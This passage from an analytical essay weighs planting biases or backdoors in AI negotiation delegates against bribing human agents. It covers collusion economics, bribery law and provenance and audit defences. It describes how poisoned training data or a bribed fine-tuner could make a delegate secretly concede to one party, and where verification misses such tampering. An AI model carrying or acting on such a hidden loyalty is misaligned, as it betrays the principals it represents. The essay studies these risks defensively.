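If it worked, this would largely solve the timing problem, because the model could wait for the agenda and then work out what its beneficiary wanted. But a beneficiary who controlled all of a leading company's most powerful systems would have little need for concessions from anyone. The scenario matters for bargaining mainly in a milder form, where a line of loyal models serve as other people's delegates and their beneficiary must still negotiate. Even then, according to the essay, an attacker would probably wait until AI can train its own successors, partly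 because installing such a loyalty would probably be too hard for one researcher without AI help.

### Near and distant bargains

If the negotiation is a few months away, the counterparty's most promising routes are tampering with the weights of a model already in use or with the data for its next fine-tuning. The counterparty can find out who trains the delegate, choose a trigger that will still occur and plan for a known issue. Distillation is also plausible if a company is about to make a cheap delegate from a tampered model, especially if both start from the same base model. Web text is a poor choice because a developer would have to collect it, keep it through filtering and finish a new pretraining run before the talks began.

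Web text is the most likely to last ten years, since it can survive retraining and a change of developer, and it costs little to keep online. It is otherwise badly suited to the purpose, because its writer must choose the message before knowing what the issue will be, and the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining mostly disappeared after clean fine-tuning. A reused dataset might last for a few model generations, while inherited weights and subliminal traits will probably disappear when the base model is replaced.

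Someone who wants to influence a distant settlement would therefore usually do better to wait until its delegates exist. Waiting would make tampering harder if security improved in the meantime, and it would be a mistake if a self-propagating loyalty became feasible early and the opportunity then closed. But on present evidence, tampering now for a bargain in the 2030s would mean risking discovery for years in return for a small chance of reaching the right delegate.

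## How does this compare with bribing a human agent?

In any single negotiation, a bribe is probably more likely to work than a bias planted in an AI delegate, because fewer things have to go right. But tampering doesn't depend on anyone in the negotiation keeping a corrupt promise, and one success can benefit the counterparty in many deals. The victim may also have fewer remedies, since the English law of bribery depends on a payment to someone who owes the victim loyalty.

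### Why corrupt bargains are hard to enforce

The economist Jean Tirole published a model of collusion in organisations in 1986. The working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), describes a worker who makes parts, a supervisor who samples them for faults, and an owner who sees only that the parts have arrived. If side payments are impossible, the owner can pay the supervisor a flat wage. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, so the owner learns the truth and can cut the worker's pay when there are faults.

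Side payments ruin this arrangement. If an honest report would cost the worker $100, the worker will pay up to $100 to suppress it, and a supervisor on a flat wage gains from any bribe. In this example the supervisor is useless, so the owner would do better not to hire one.

Much like the supervisor, a human negotiator learns how far the counterparty would go and reports to a principal who often cannot check. An agent negotiating rent for a tenant, for instance, could take a bribe from the landlord and falsely tell the tenant that the landlord refuses to lower the rent.

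Tirole identifies one case in which side payments do no harm. The supervisor must be indifferent to risk and receive the whole financial result, leaving the owner with a fixed income. Real agents usually receive only a share. Suppose an agent earns a share *c* of the principal's gains, and the counterparty wants a concession worth 15 units. The concession costs the agent 15*c*, so any bribe between 15*c* and 15 leaves both the agent and the counterparty better off, ignoring conscience and the fear of getting caught. The bribe must exceed 1.5 units if the agent's commission is 10%, and 7.5 units if it is 50%.

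A principal can make a human agent more expensive to bribe by paying a larger commission, which gives the agent more to lose. This has no effect on an AI delegate, which has no income. The principal could still influence the company that supplies the delegate by paying it a share of the savings.

The briber's main difficulty is that neither side can sue if the other breaks the deal. In a 2025 judgment on car loans, the UK Supreme Court cites an 1878 case in which judges called such an agreement corrupt and unenforceable, whatever its effect on the person bribed. Whoever acts first, the briber by paying or the agent by conceding, may get nothing in return.

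According to Tirole, people usually solve this problem by dealing with each other repeatedly, so that anyone who cheats loses future favours. In short relationships they must rely on a sense of honour, social custom or reluctance to hurt someone face to face. They also tend to avoid cash, because it can serve as evidence, and use other rewards instead, such as a defence contractor giving a job to an official it used to deal with.

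A principal can make these bargains even less stable. The economist Leonardo Felli models the penalty a person faces for walking away from a side deal. The principal can compensate a colluder who walks away and uses or reports what they learned in the corrupt talks. This makes the other colluder less willing to start such talks.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds an advance payment to Tirole's model. The worker pays the supervisor beforehand not to check at all, instead of paying later for a false report. Tampering with an AI delegate also happens in advance, but once the bias is in the weights, the buyer no longer relies on a promise. The tampering may fail for technical reasons, but not through second thoughts or a better offer, either of which could lead a bribed supervisor to back out.

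This difference affects the usual defences. Tirole suggests that organisations move staff around, hire outside consultants for short periods and replace personal discretion with fixed rules. The first two work by preventing long relationships, which tilting a model does not require. Fixed rules would still help. For example, software that blocks any settlement below a set figure limits the damage from both a bribed human and a tilted delegate.

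### What bribers pay

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, examined 427 concluded cases of bribery of foreign public officials from February 1999 to June 2014 in its 2014 Foreign Bribery Report. According to WealthBriefing, bribes averaged $13.8 million, 10.9% of the transaction value and 34.5% of the profits. Eight bribes exceeded 25% of the transaction value, and the largest offer in a single scheme was $1.4 billion, according to a summary by the law firm HFW, *OECD Foreign Bribery Report* (2015). A few huge schemes may account for much of the dollar average, so the percentages are a better guide.

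Investigators discovered these bribes and pursued the cases to a conclusion, and smaller or better-hidden bribes may have different terms. Most were also paid to win public contracts, so the briber often gained business it might otherwise have lost. A party that wants only a better price on a deal that will happen anyway has less to gain and would probably offer less.

English cases about private agents give more figures. The seller of a Monaco hotel paid the buyers' negotiator €10 million, or 4.7% of the €211.5 million sale price. A tobacco supplier paid a customer's buyers 2.5% of purchases totalling £28,000. A mine owner paid a 10% commission to a man who turned out to be managing director of the syndicate buying the mine. These are only the cases that reached court, but they suggest that a few per cent of the price can be enough to compromise an agent.

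### The two methods side by side

| | Bribed human agent | Tampered AI delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A new payment for each agent, often larger for larger deals | Mostly fixed: little for the data itself, possibly a lot to get it into the right model |
| Precision | Can follow a detailed request and adjust as the talks change | Repeats what it learned in training, and may concede to the wrong party or on the wrong point |
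| Reliability | May keep the money and do nothing, or report the offer | Later training may erase the tilt; otherwise it works at a fairly steady rate |
| Continuing payment | Likely, and the agent can threaten to talk | None for the model, though a paid supplier could ask for more |
| Witnesses | At least the agent, and usually others | None if the counterparty acts alone; otherwise the supplier's people |
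| Reuse | Only in deals that the agent handles | In every deal the model handles, until someone replaces it or discovers the tilt |
| Testability before the talks | Almost none, since making the offer exposes the plan | Good if the delegate is on public sale; none for web text until the developer releases the model |
| Evidence left behind | Payments, messages and a person who can testify | Training data, weights and transcripts, which may not identify anyone |

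The entries for AI delegates are mostly inferences from the experiments in earlier sections, none of which involved a real counterparty.

For the briber, a human agent's greatest advantage is precision. The counterparty can ask a bribed lawyer to give way on the penalty clause but not on the delivery date, and to make it look like a hard-won compromise. If the client's finance director unexpectedly joins the talks, the lawyer can wait for a better moment. Nobody has trained an AI delegate to act this flexibly for a hidden beneficiary.

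The clearest advantage of tampering with an AI delegate over bribing a human agent is that the tampering can be tested. A briber can't rehearse with a human agent, and an agent who refuses the offer becomes a witness to it. If a delegate is on sale to the public, a counterparty can buy access like any other customer and see how often the planted behaviour appears, so it knows roughly what to expect before the real talks. The test is imperfect because the real principal may give the delegate different instructions or use a different version.

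People other than the recipient usually know about a bribe. The OECD found that company leaders were involved in or at least knew about the bribery in most of its cases, and that most of the corrupt transactions used intermediaries. A counterparty that plants text on its own website to influence an AI delegate's training may not need to involve anyone else.

### A calculation with invented probabilities

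A rough calculation shows what reuse would have to achieve. Suppose a counterparty hopes to gain 15 units by either planting data or bribing a human negotiator, as in the earlier example of a delegate that accepts 35 units instead of an even 50. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the previous step succeeded.

P(planting works) = P(data admitted) × P(tilt survives training) × P(tilt reaches the delegate used) × P(tilt activates)

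= 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.021

P(bribe works) = P(agent accepts) × P(agent performs)

= 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

Multiplying by 15 gives an expected gain of 0.315 units from planting and 3.6 from the bribe, before costs and penalties. The bribe is therefore worth about 11.4 times as much in a single binding settlement, where planting can't be reused. The counterparty would have to be able to use one planting effort in twelve such negotiations to match one bribe.

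The bribe itself can change this result considerably. If the counterparty pays *b* units as soon as the agent accepts, its expected net gain is

0.3 × (0.8 × 15 − *b*) = 3.6 − 0.3*b*

If the 100 units at stake are the transaction value, a bribe at the Monaco hotel's rate would be 4.7 units. That would leave an expected gain of 2.19, which planting could match in seven negotiations. A bribe at the OECD average would be 10.9 units and leave only 0.33, about what planting brings in from one negotiation. Planting has its own costs, which would raise the number of negotiations needed. The estimate of twelve negotiations is the right order of magnitude only if both bribes and planted data are cheap compared with the concession.

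The calculation also assumes that the counterparty can use the bribed agent only once, but the tobacco supplier's payments covered purchases over many years. A tilted delegate has the advantage mainly when the counterparty deals with many principals who all use the same product, as an insurer or a chain of dealerships might.

### Correlated outcomes

Planting the data once and using it in twelve negotiations gives an expected gain of 12 × 0.315 = 3.78 units. This average is the same whether the outcomes are independent or closely linked, but the risk of getting nothing is much higher if they are linked.

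| How the twelve negotiations are linked | Chance of at least one concession |
|---|---|
| Every step succeeds or fails separately in each one | 22% |
| Admission and survival are shared; reaching the delegate and activating are separate | 9% |
| All use the same delegate, so only activation is separate | 3% |

The last row is the most realistic for a single popular product. The first three steps all succeed with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the counterparty has a 97% chance of getting nothing from any of the talks. In the other 3% of cases, it gets an average of 8.4 concessions worth 126 units. Twelve independent bribes would produce at least one concession 96% of the time, but at twelve times the expense and with twelve chances of someone reporting the offer. A large company could treat planting as a cheap gamble, but a counterparty that needs one particular concession could not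 rely on it.

One principal who exposes a tilted delegate can also end the scheme everywhere, whereas exposing one bribed agent may not expose the others. To match one bribe, planting a tilt must produce 0.24 concessions on average. Planting works in only 3% of cases, so it must produce an average of 0.24/0.03 = 8 concessions when it works. If the tilt is discovered with probability *p* after each concession, the average number of concessions before discovery is at most 1/*p*. If *p* is greater than one in eight, planting therefore can't match even one bribe, even ignoring costs, however many negotiations lie ahead.

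The steps may also affect one another, because a developer whose filters admit poisoned text may be small and careless, with few customers. The chance that the tilt reaches the delegate in use should then be lower than 0.3. If it is 0.1, planting poisoned text needs 35 negotiations to match a bribe.

### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one part of the calculation at a time, again leaving out costs.

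| Change | Expected gain from planting | Expected gain from a bribe | Negotiations needed to match one bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 3.6 | 12 |
| Clean training on bargaining cuts survival to 0.05 | 0.0315 | 3.6 | 115 |
| One product dominates, so the tilt reaches the delegate used with probability 0.9 | 0.945 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Human agents accept with probability 0.1 and perform with probability 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.75 | 3 |
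| The counterparty bribes the delegate's last fine-tuner | 2.835 | 3.6 | 2 |

Backdoor survival is the most uncertain input, because experiments have given conflicting results on whether clean preference training removes a backdoor. Depending on which result applies to bargaining, planting a backdoor could be worth up to twice the starting estimate or close to nothing.

The second change in the table, a dominant product, would require no action by an attacker. Today a counterparty must guess which of several competing delegates the other side will use. If most households came to use the same one or two, that guess would become easy, and a successful tilt would affect far more deals.

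### Paying a supplier is still bribery

The last row of the table assumes that the supplier accepts with probability 0.3, like the human negotiator. It gives the tilt a 0.9 chance of surviving, because little or no training follows, and a certain route to the delegate. The result is

0.3 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.189

This probability is nine times that for planted public data and not far below the 0.24 for bribing a negotiator. Most of the improvement comes from bribing a person again, this time someone who works for the company that trains the delegate. That person is just as able as a negotiator to refuse, reveal the bribe or demand more money later.

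The enforcement problem also remains, though it is milder. A supplier could take the money and deliver an honest model, but the counterparty could withhold part of the payment until it had tested the finished delegate. It could not test a human negotiator this way before the talks. Testing does not guarantee that the delegate will keep favoring the counterparty, since the supplier could later retrain it or sell influence over it to a rival as well.

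A supplier's employees may also feel less guilt than a negotiator. Tirole mentions the fear of hurting someone face to face as one reason people keep their word in a short relationship. That fear could also stop a negotiator from betraying a client they deal with in person. A contractor who writes a few odd training examples will never meet the tenants who pay too much rent because of them. This suggests that 0.3 may be too low for suppliers, though the research discussed so far has no data on this.

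### The law on secret commissions

English courts have dealt with bribed agents for well over a century, and their remedies are strict. In *FHR European Ventures LLP and others v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (UK Supreme Court, 2014), a group of investors had hired Cedar, a hotel consultancy, to negotiate the purchase of the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel in 2004. The seller had also agreed to pay Cedar €10 million if the sale went through. The trial judge found that Cedar had not properly disclosed this agreement to the investors.

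Cedar had to hand over the €10 million, but the parties disputed whether the investors owned that money or merely had a claim for an equal sum. The court decided that an agent holds a bribe on trust for the principal, so the money belongs to the principal. The principal can therefore take it ahead of ordinary creditors if the agent goes bankrupt, and can claim a house the agent has bought with it.

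The second leading case, the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), concerned car finance. Three sets of customers had bought cars on credit that the dealers arranged. The lenders paid the dealers commissions, which the customers knew little or nothing about. The customers argued that the commissions were bribes, and the Court of Appeal had ruled in their favour.

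The Supreme Court kept the civil wrong of bribery, which the lenders had asked it to abolish, but rejected the customers' bribery claims. A bribe, in this sense, is a payment to someone who owes another party a fiduciary duty, which is a duty of single-minded loyalty that excludes the person's own interests. The payer must know that the recipient is acting for that party, and the party must not have given fully informed consent. Car dealers owe no such duty when they arrange a loan, because everyone can see that they are trying to sell a car. The court remarked that someone can offer to find the best deal without offering to act altruistically.

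A claimant who proves these elements has unusually little left to prove. The UK Supreme Court confirmed that the claimant does not have to show why the briber paid, that anyone was dishonest, or that the money influenced the agent. Judges treat the influence as certain and hear no evidence against it. They also assume that the principal lost at least the amount of the bribe. In the tobacco case, a jury found the prices fair and awarded a farthing, but the appeal court made the supplier pay the full £700.

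Suppose a human agent takes a bribe of 5 units to settle for 35 instead of 50. The principal can recover the 5 units from the agent or the briber without proving any loss, or can claim 15 in damages if they prove that loss, but cannot collect both. The principal can also rescind the deal, which cancels it and returns both sides to where they started. That may be impossible if the goods are gone or the work is done, but the principal can still end the arrangement for the future.

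Vague disclosure doesn't protect the briber. The Supreme Court overruled an earlier decision that had treated a warning that a lender "may" pay commission as enough to defeat part of a claim. The agent must disclose every material fact, and the briber or agent has to prove that the agent did. If a delegate's provider owed its customers a fiduciary duty, a line in its terms of service about payments from "partners" would probably not be enough disclosure.

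One of the car buyers, Marcus Johnson, did win under a separate statute on unfair credit agreements. His dealer's commission was 25% of the amount he borrowed and 55% of what he paid in interest and fees. According to the paperwork, the dealer used a select panel of lenders, but one lender had the right of first refusal. The statute does not require a fiduciary duty, but it covers only credit, so someone whose delegate overpaid for a sofa in cash could not use it.

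### When the bribe goes to a supplier, or to nobody

Courts developed these rules for people, and a fiduciary duty arises when someone consciously takes responsibility for another person's affairs, which an AI delegate cannot do in law. The company that runs the delegate might owe the duty instead. To support this, the principal could argue that the delegate negotiates on the principal's behalf and may have power to accept a deal, whereas the car dealers had no authority to commit their customers. But the Supreme Court said that judges should not normally expect a commercial party to set its own interests aside. The outcome would depend heavily on the contract.

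If a counterparty bribes a data contractor, the principal is in a weaker position. The contractor probably owes no loyalty to customers it has never heard of, so the payment may not count as a bribe against those customers. The Supreme Court imagined a similar case, in which a competitor pays an ordinary employee to sabotage an industrial process. It said other wrongs would cover this, including deceit, conspiracy and inducing a breach of contract. But the victim in that example was the employer, whose equivalent here is the AI developer. The developer may have lost nothing, while the tenant who overpaid must find another basis for a claim and prove the loss.

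The principal's position is weakest when nobody took any money because the counterparty either broke into a supplier's systems or published text and waited for it to enter the training data. The principal then has no bribe to recover and cannot rely on the court's rule that treats influence as certain. They would have to show that the planted material changed the model, that the change caused the concession, and what an untampered delegate would have achieved. This could be very difficult, since untampered delegates also make many bad deals.

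An intruder has plainly acted unlawfully, but published text is a harder case. If a lorry manufacturer fills the web with praise for its lorries and hauliers' delegates then overpay for them, the manufacturer's conduct may look much like ordinary advertising. A hidden trigger would be better evidence of bad intent, but the 2025 judgment concerned payments and did not decide whether a court should cancel a contract because of a hidden trigger.

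The parties could close part of this gap themselves. Before talks began, each could promise that it had not paid for or attempted any change to the other's delegate, and let the other cancel the deal if the promise was false. The victim would then have to prove only that the tampering or the attempt took place, not a bribe, a fiduciary duty or the size of the loss. Such a clause would help little if no court could undo the agreement. The Monaco investors waited almost ten years from the hotel sale to the final ruling, and a settlement that AI systems were already enforcing might be impossible to reverse by then.

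## What would records of data and weights reveal?

Good records can show where a dataset or model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. But a bribed supplier can sign poisoned data correctly and pass every check, because records don't show whether the content is harmful. Records protect best against people who alter or swap files. They also help after a suspicious deal, when an investigator needs to know whose data was used to train the delegate.

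### Origin, alteration and harm

Suppose a labelling firm sends a developer 10,000 example negotiations, and 100 of them teach a delegate to accept the first offer from one particular dealer. Provenance records would show that the right firm sent the file and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether the examples would make a delegate bargain badly. To find out whether they would, the developer has to screen the examples. If the developer checked only the provenance records, the 100 examples would go into training.

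The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with US, Australian, New Zealand and British counterparts, recommends attaching signed metadata to media files to record their origin and any edits, but warns that this metadata alone does not show whether the content is true.

### How hashes, signatures and logs work

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even one character gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. A developer who knows the correct hash can therefore detect any change to a dataset. But a hash does not identify who made the file, and an intruder who replaces both the file and its published hash will go unnoticed.

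Digital signatures deal with that problem. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. The NSA guidance recommends signing the original dataset and having whoever revises it sign the revision. *Sentry* (2025) applies this to datasets and models using Sigstore, an existing framework for signing software, and a log that lets outsiders verify the signatures. A signature proves only that the signer had the key, so an intruder who stole a supplier's key, perhaps in a breach like Mercor's, could sign as the supplier.

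A bill of materials for a model can list the datasets, the base model and the training settings, with a hash for each file. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that generates and signs this list during training, so nobody has to reconstruct it later. So far, the system handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images, not language models.

A training log also records the order of events. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

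*h*ₜ = H(*h*ₜ₋₁, *record*ₜ)

Here H is the hash function and *record*ₜ describes step *t*, such as which batch of data the developer used. Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so a developer that has published the latest hash cannot rewrite the log undetected.

*Atlas* (2025) links the stages of a model's development in a similar way. The record for each stage contains hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished delegate back to the original datasets. *Atlas* stores the records in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. To prove that a record is one of a million in the tree, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

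A developer could train on one dataset and later claim to have used a more innocent one. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) therefore proposes logging the hashes of datasets before training begins. But the developer could log a clean dataset, train on something else and record the resulting weights. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) acknowledges this gap in its own training ledger. An auditor checks that the data matches its hash, the chain is unbroken, the first and last models are the right ones, and the reported test results agree with the entries, but these checks don't show that the training took place as recorded.

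### What the records would show about each kind of tampering

| Tampering | What accurate records show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted web text | Where and when the developer collected the page, and whether the copy has changed since | That someone planted the text before collection |
| Bribed supplier | Which supplier sent each batch and who signed each revision | The bribe, and the harm in correctly signed examples |
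| Altered open-weight model | Whether the file is the one its publisher signed | Changes the publisher made before signing |
| Model swapped after an audit | Whether the weights in use match the audited ones | Changes to anything the hash leaves out, such as the deployment instructions |

Records work best against someone swapping the model after an audit. The auditor records the hash of the model it tested, and the delegate's servers load only a model with that hash. The hash must also cover the instructions and any adapters, since AISLE planted a backdoor with a single adapter.

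A signature check will fail if someone distributes a tampered copy of an open-weight model under a well-known developer's name, but a counterparty that fine-tunes the model and publishes it under its own name can sign it validly.

Records of web text begin when the developer collects the page, so a comment planted before then becomes part of the authentic copy. If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, an attacker can buy a lapsed address and put new text there, but a hash stored with the address will reveal the change.

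A valid signature on poisoned data is still useful to a developer because it identifies who signed it. If the dealer's 100 examples are discovered, the developer can find every batch from the same source and every model trained on those batches. A contractor who has to sign each dialogue may also be more reluctant to take a bribe. This works only if the labelling firm records who wrote each dialogue instead of signing the whole batch as a company.

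The NSA guidance also suggests requiring data and model providers to certify that their systems contain no known compromised data. Because this covers only known compromises, a provider's manager who was unaware that a contractor had taken a bribe could truthfully sign the certificate. If the manager did know, signing would be a lie, which might at least give the developer a legal claim against the provider.

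### Proving that the declared data produced the model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The developer hands over the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier could repeat the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original, so the paper proposes tests that take less.

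One test relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For a training example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the paper measures memorisation as

M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

where loss is the model's prediction error. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the developer claims to have used *d*. If it does not, the developer may have skipped the example or invented the checkpoint.

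Another safeguard makes the order of the training data depend on a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character would produce a completely different order, so a dishonest developer cannot easily find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

The memorisation test cannot reveal extra, undeclared data, because the verifier does not know which examples to test. To find it, the verifier has to retrain parts of the run and compare the resulting weights. Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and retraining exposed the undeclared computer code they had added to one segment of training, at 5% of the segment's size. But that code came to roughly 25 million tokens in a segment of about 490 million, nearly 60 times the 420,000 poisoned tokens that Souly and colleagues needed to produce a reliable backdoor. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that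 their method cannot detect small additions or inserted backdoors.

The method also excludes reinforcement learning, because the training data does not exist before training begins. So it would not cover a delegate that learns by practising against simulated buyers.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses undeclared data more directly. Its system records a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at every update, adds it to a signed log, and replays a random sample of updates to check them. In tests where undeclared data was spread evenly through training, replaying 1% of updates detected it almost every time at the doses that earlier poisoning studies had found effective.

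Concentrating the data in a few updates would make it harder to catch. In a simplified model, if undeclared data affects *k* updates and the system replays each update with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 1%, the chance of replaying at least one affected update is 99% when the data affects 459 updates, but only about 10% when it affects ten. Replaying 10% of updates would raise the chance for ten affected updates to 65%, but would take more compute. The 250 documents from the Souly experiments would fit into one update of a large training run. However, those experiments scattered the documents at random, so they do not show that a backdoor would last if the model were trained on all of them at once.

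The system also depends on a concealed program that runs on the trainer's machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or alter this program, but a corrupt employee with deep access would be well placed to try.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which every step can be repeated exactly. Normally, two kinds of computer get slightly different weights from the same training step, because they add numbers in different orders and round differently. Gensyn, the company behind the project, fixed the order of every calculation so that different machines would get identical results. It published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone with a suitable computer can replay a step and compare the result with the published hash. At the speed of the original run, one of its 48 chips would need more than three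 and a half years to replay everything, so Gensyn relies on many auditors each checking a few steps.

Even a complete replay would not expose planted web text. About 80% of Open-1B's training data came from two public web collections, and Gensyn relied mainly on the filters their publishers had already applied. If one of the collections contained a backdoor, every audited step would still pass. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove biases, although publishing the data lets others look for them. The audit also covers only pretraining, so it would miss tampering by a bribed fine-tuning supplier, which would happen later.

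A developer that will not show anyone its data or weights could use a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a claim without revealing the information behind it. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proving a whole training run this way impractical because it would take far too much computation. In their system, the developer commits to a fixed set of weights. An auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on them. The proof does not show where the training data came from, and an auditor who does not know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to include it in the test.

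| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What a pass does not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training computation for the new tests, plus any retraining | Small undeclared additions, including backdoors |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Poison in the declared data |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About five times the usual training cost | Poison in the published data, or added in later fine-tuning |
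| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the parts of the model covered | Bad behaviour on texts the auditor did not choose |

The three methods that check training itself have been applied to models of up to about 2 billion parameters, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has roughly 200 times as many. Few developers would accept a fivefold increase in the cost of pretraining a leading model. A company might accept the same increase when fine-tuning a delegate on a few thousand bargaining examples, which is also the stage where a bribe is most likely to work.

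### Tracing a concession back to training text

After a suspicious deal, an investigator might look for the training text that taught the delegate to concede. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The tool finds passages in a model's reply that also appear word for word in that data. It uses an alphabetical index of the text that follows every position in the corpus, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. For one OLMo model, it searches 3.2 billion documents, including the fine-tuning data, in about 4.5 seconds per reply. It shows the documents that contain the longest and most unusual matches, often with the original web address.

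Searching the training data for the delegate's words would reveal little about an ordinary concession. A sentence such as "We accept your offer" appears in many honest documents, and the trigger is more likely to be in the counterparty's message than in the delegate's reply. The investigator would do better to search for the counterparty's name or odd phrases from its messages. Dozens of dialogues in which a tenant's agent gives in to one particular landlord would be strong evidence that someone had planted them.

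A search for exact wording also misses text that has the same meaning in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at finding the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke up the match. Example negotiations that taught one habit in many different wordings would cause the same problem.

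Liu and colleagues warn in the OLMoTrace paper that a match does not prove the text caused the reply. *TRAK* (2023) describes a method meant to identify the training examples responsible for a model's output. One of its tests was to find the documents from which a language model had learned new facts during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues think influence functions, an older way to estimate how training examples affect outputs, require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

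The developer can test whether a suspect batch of fine-tuning data caused the problem by retraining the delegate without it. If the new version stops conceding to the landlord and otherwise bargains normally, the batch was probably responsible. The developer would need to repeat the training several times, because separate runs can differ by chance. The comparison would also help a court estimate what an untampered delegate would have achieved, which a victim may have to prove when there is no bribe to recover. The developer can do this only if it has kept the data, the earlier weights and a record of which supplier sent each batch.

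### How much developers record

Forethought's January 2026 research note on data poisoning sorts developers' security into three levels. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or instructions, audits the trained model for hidden loyalties, and tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way. Plan B leaves out the data tracking, and Plan C includes only the audits.

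The note's author suspects, without offering evidence, that leading AI companies were at Plan C. If that was right, poisoning a leading company's data would have been an unnecessarily difficult way to bias a delegate. An insider could have replaced the audited version with one fine-tuned to be disloyal, without touching the training data.

Under Plan B, the audit applies to the model people use, but if it finds a problem, the company may be unable to tell which data caused it or which other models used the same data. Plan A lets the company filter the data before training and consult it during an audit. Plan A still depends on someone recognising bad data, and the note suggests that an attacker with access to a half-trained model might create examples that look harmless but change the model's behaviour in a way the attacker chose. The note therefore recommends extra caution with any data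 created during training.

Forethought thinks companies will probably reach Plan A before AI is capable enough for such attacks to be catastrophic, partly because AI could speed up the engineering. That prediction is about leading developers and attempts to seize power. A small firm that adapts someone else's model to negotiate rents has far less at stake and may not audit the result.

### Official rules and guidance

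The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. The template covers the model and its provider, the data sources (public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data), and how the provider handled copyright restrictions and illegal content.

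According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to start a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. By 12 January 2026, an exhaustive search had found five summaries, none from a major provider. That search took place before enforcement was due to begin, so it may be weak evidence of how providers behave now.

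Even a complete summary would reveal little about tampering. It is mainly meant to help people enforce rights such as copyright, and the law calls for it to be broad rather than technically detailed. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the 420,000 poisoned tokens from the Souly experiments would make up about 0.000004%. A tenant might learn from the summary that the model was trained on crawled websites and private datasets, but not that one contractor wrote 100 strange dialogues. A firm that only fine-tunes an existing model for negotiation may not have to publish a summary of its own.

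The American guidance is closer to what a negotiator's principal would need. Besides signatures and certificates, the NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only record of changes to the data, so that no single person can alter it unnoticed. They also advise organisations to be cautious about any base model whose developer gives no assurances about its data. But these are only recommendations for organisations. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. A household that uses a delegate to negotiate its rent would have to rely on the delegate's provider to follow the advice.

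### What a principal could demand

A tenant who uses a delegate through an app never sees its data or weights. Publishing the model's hash would not help her much, because she cannot compute the hash of a model running on someone else's servers. She could still ask the provider for:

- the name and version of the base model, with notice before the model or its instructions change
- the names of the companies that fine-tuned it or supplied examples, and any business they do with landlords
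- a commitment to keep the data, weights and logs long enough to settle a dispute
- an inspection by an independent auditor who can see the confidential records.

The request about business ties needs no cryptography and may be the most useful one against a bribed supplier. A valid signature would not reveal that the firm training the tenants' delegate also sells rent-setting software to landlords. The request would force the firm to disclose its ordinary contracts or lie about them, though it would not expose a secret bribe.

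One tenant has little power to insist on any of this, but a tenants' association that brings thousands of customers might have enough. The association could also assemble its own bargaining examples and require the provider to train on them. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a system in which an authority maintains approved datasets and each of a model's replies comes with a cryptographic proof linking the reply to one of those datasets. The user can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights. The association would also need assurance about the base model and any other training, because proof that a delegate learned from approved data doesn't rule out that it learned from other data too.

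Before talks on a large, binding settlement begin, each party could deposit its delegate's weights, instructions and training records with a neutral third party and give the other side only the hashes. Neither could then swap its delegate or rewrite its records without risking exposure. If one side had already tampered with the other's delegate, the deposit would preserve the tampered weights. The victim could examine them after a bad deal but would have had no warning beforehand.

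## What can inspecting the data and testing the delegate reveal?

Even a developer that knows where its training data came from has to read the data, or test the model trained on it, to find out whether the data is harmful. In the most relevant experiment, an AI screener picked out some of the poisoned examples. Auditors who could only talk to the finished models found nothing until they knew whom the models favoured. Bargaining is easier to test than most behaviour, because an auditor can repeat a negotiation with a different name for the other party and compare the prices.

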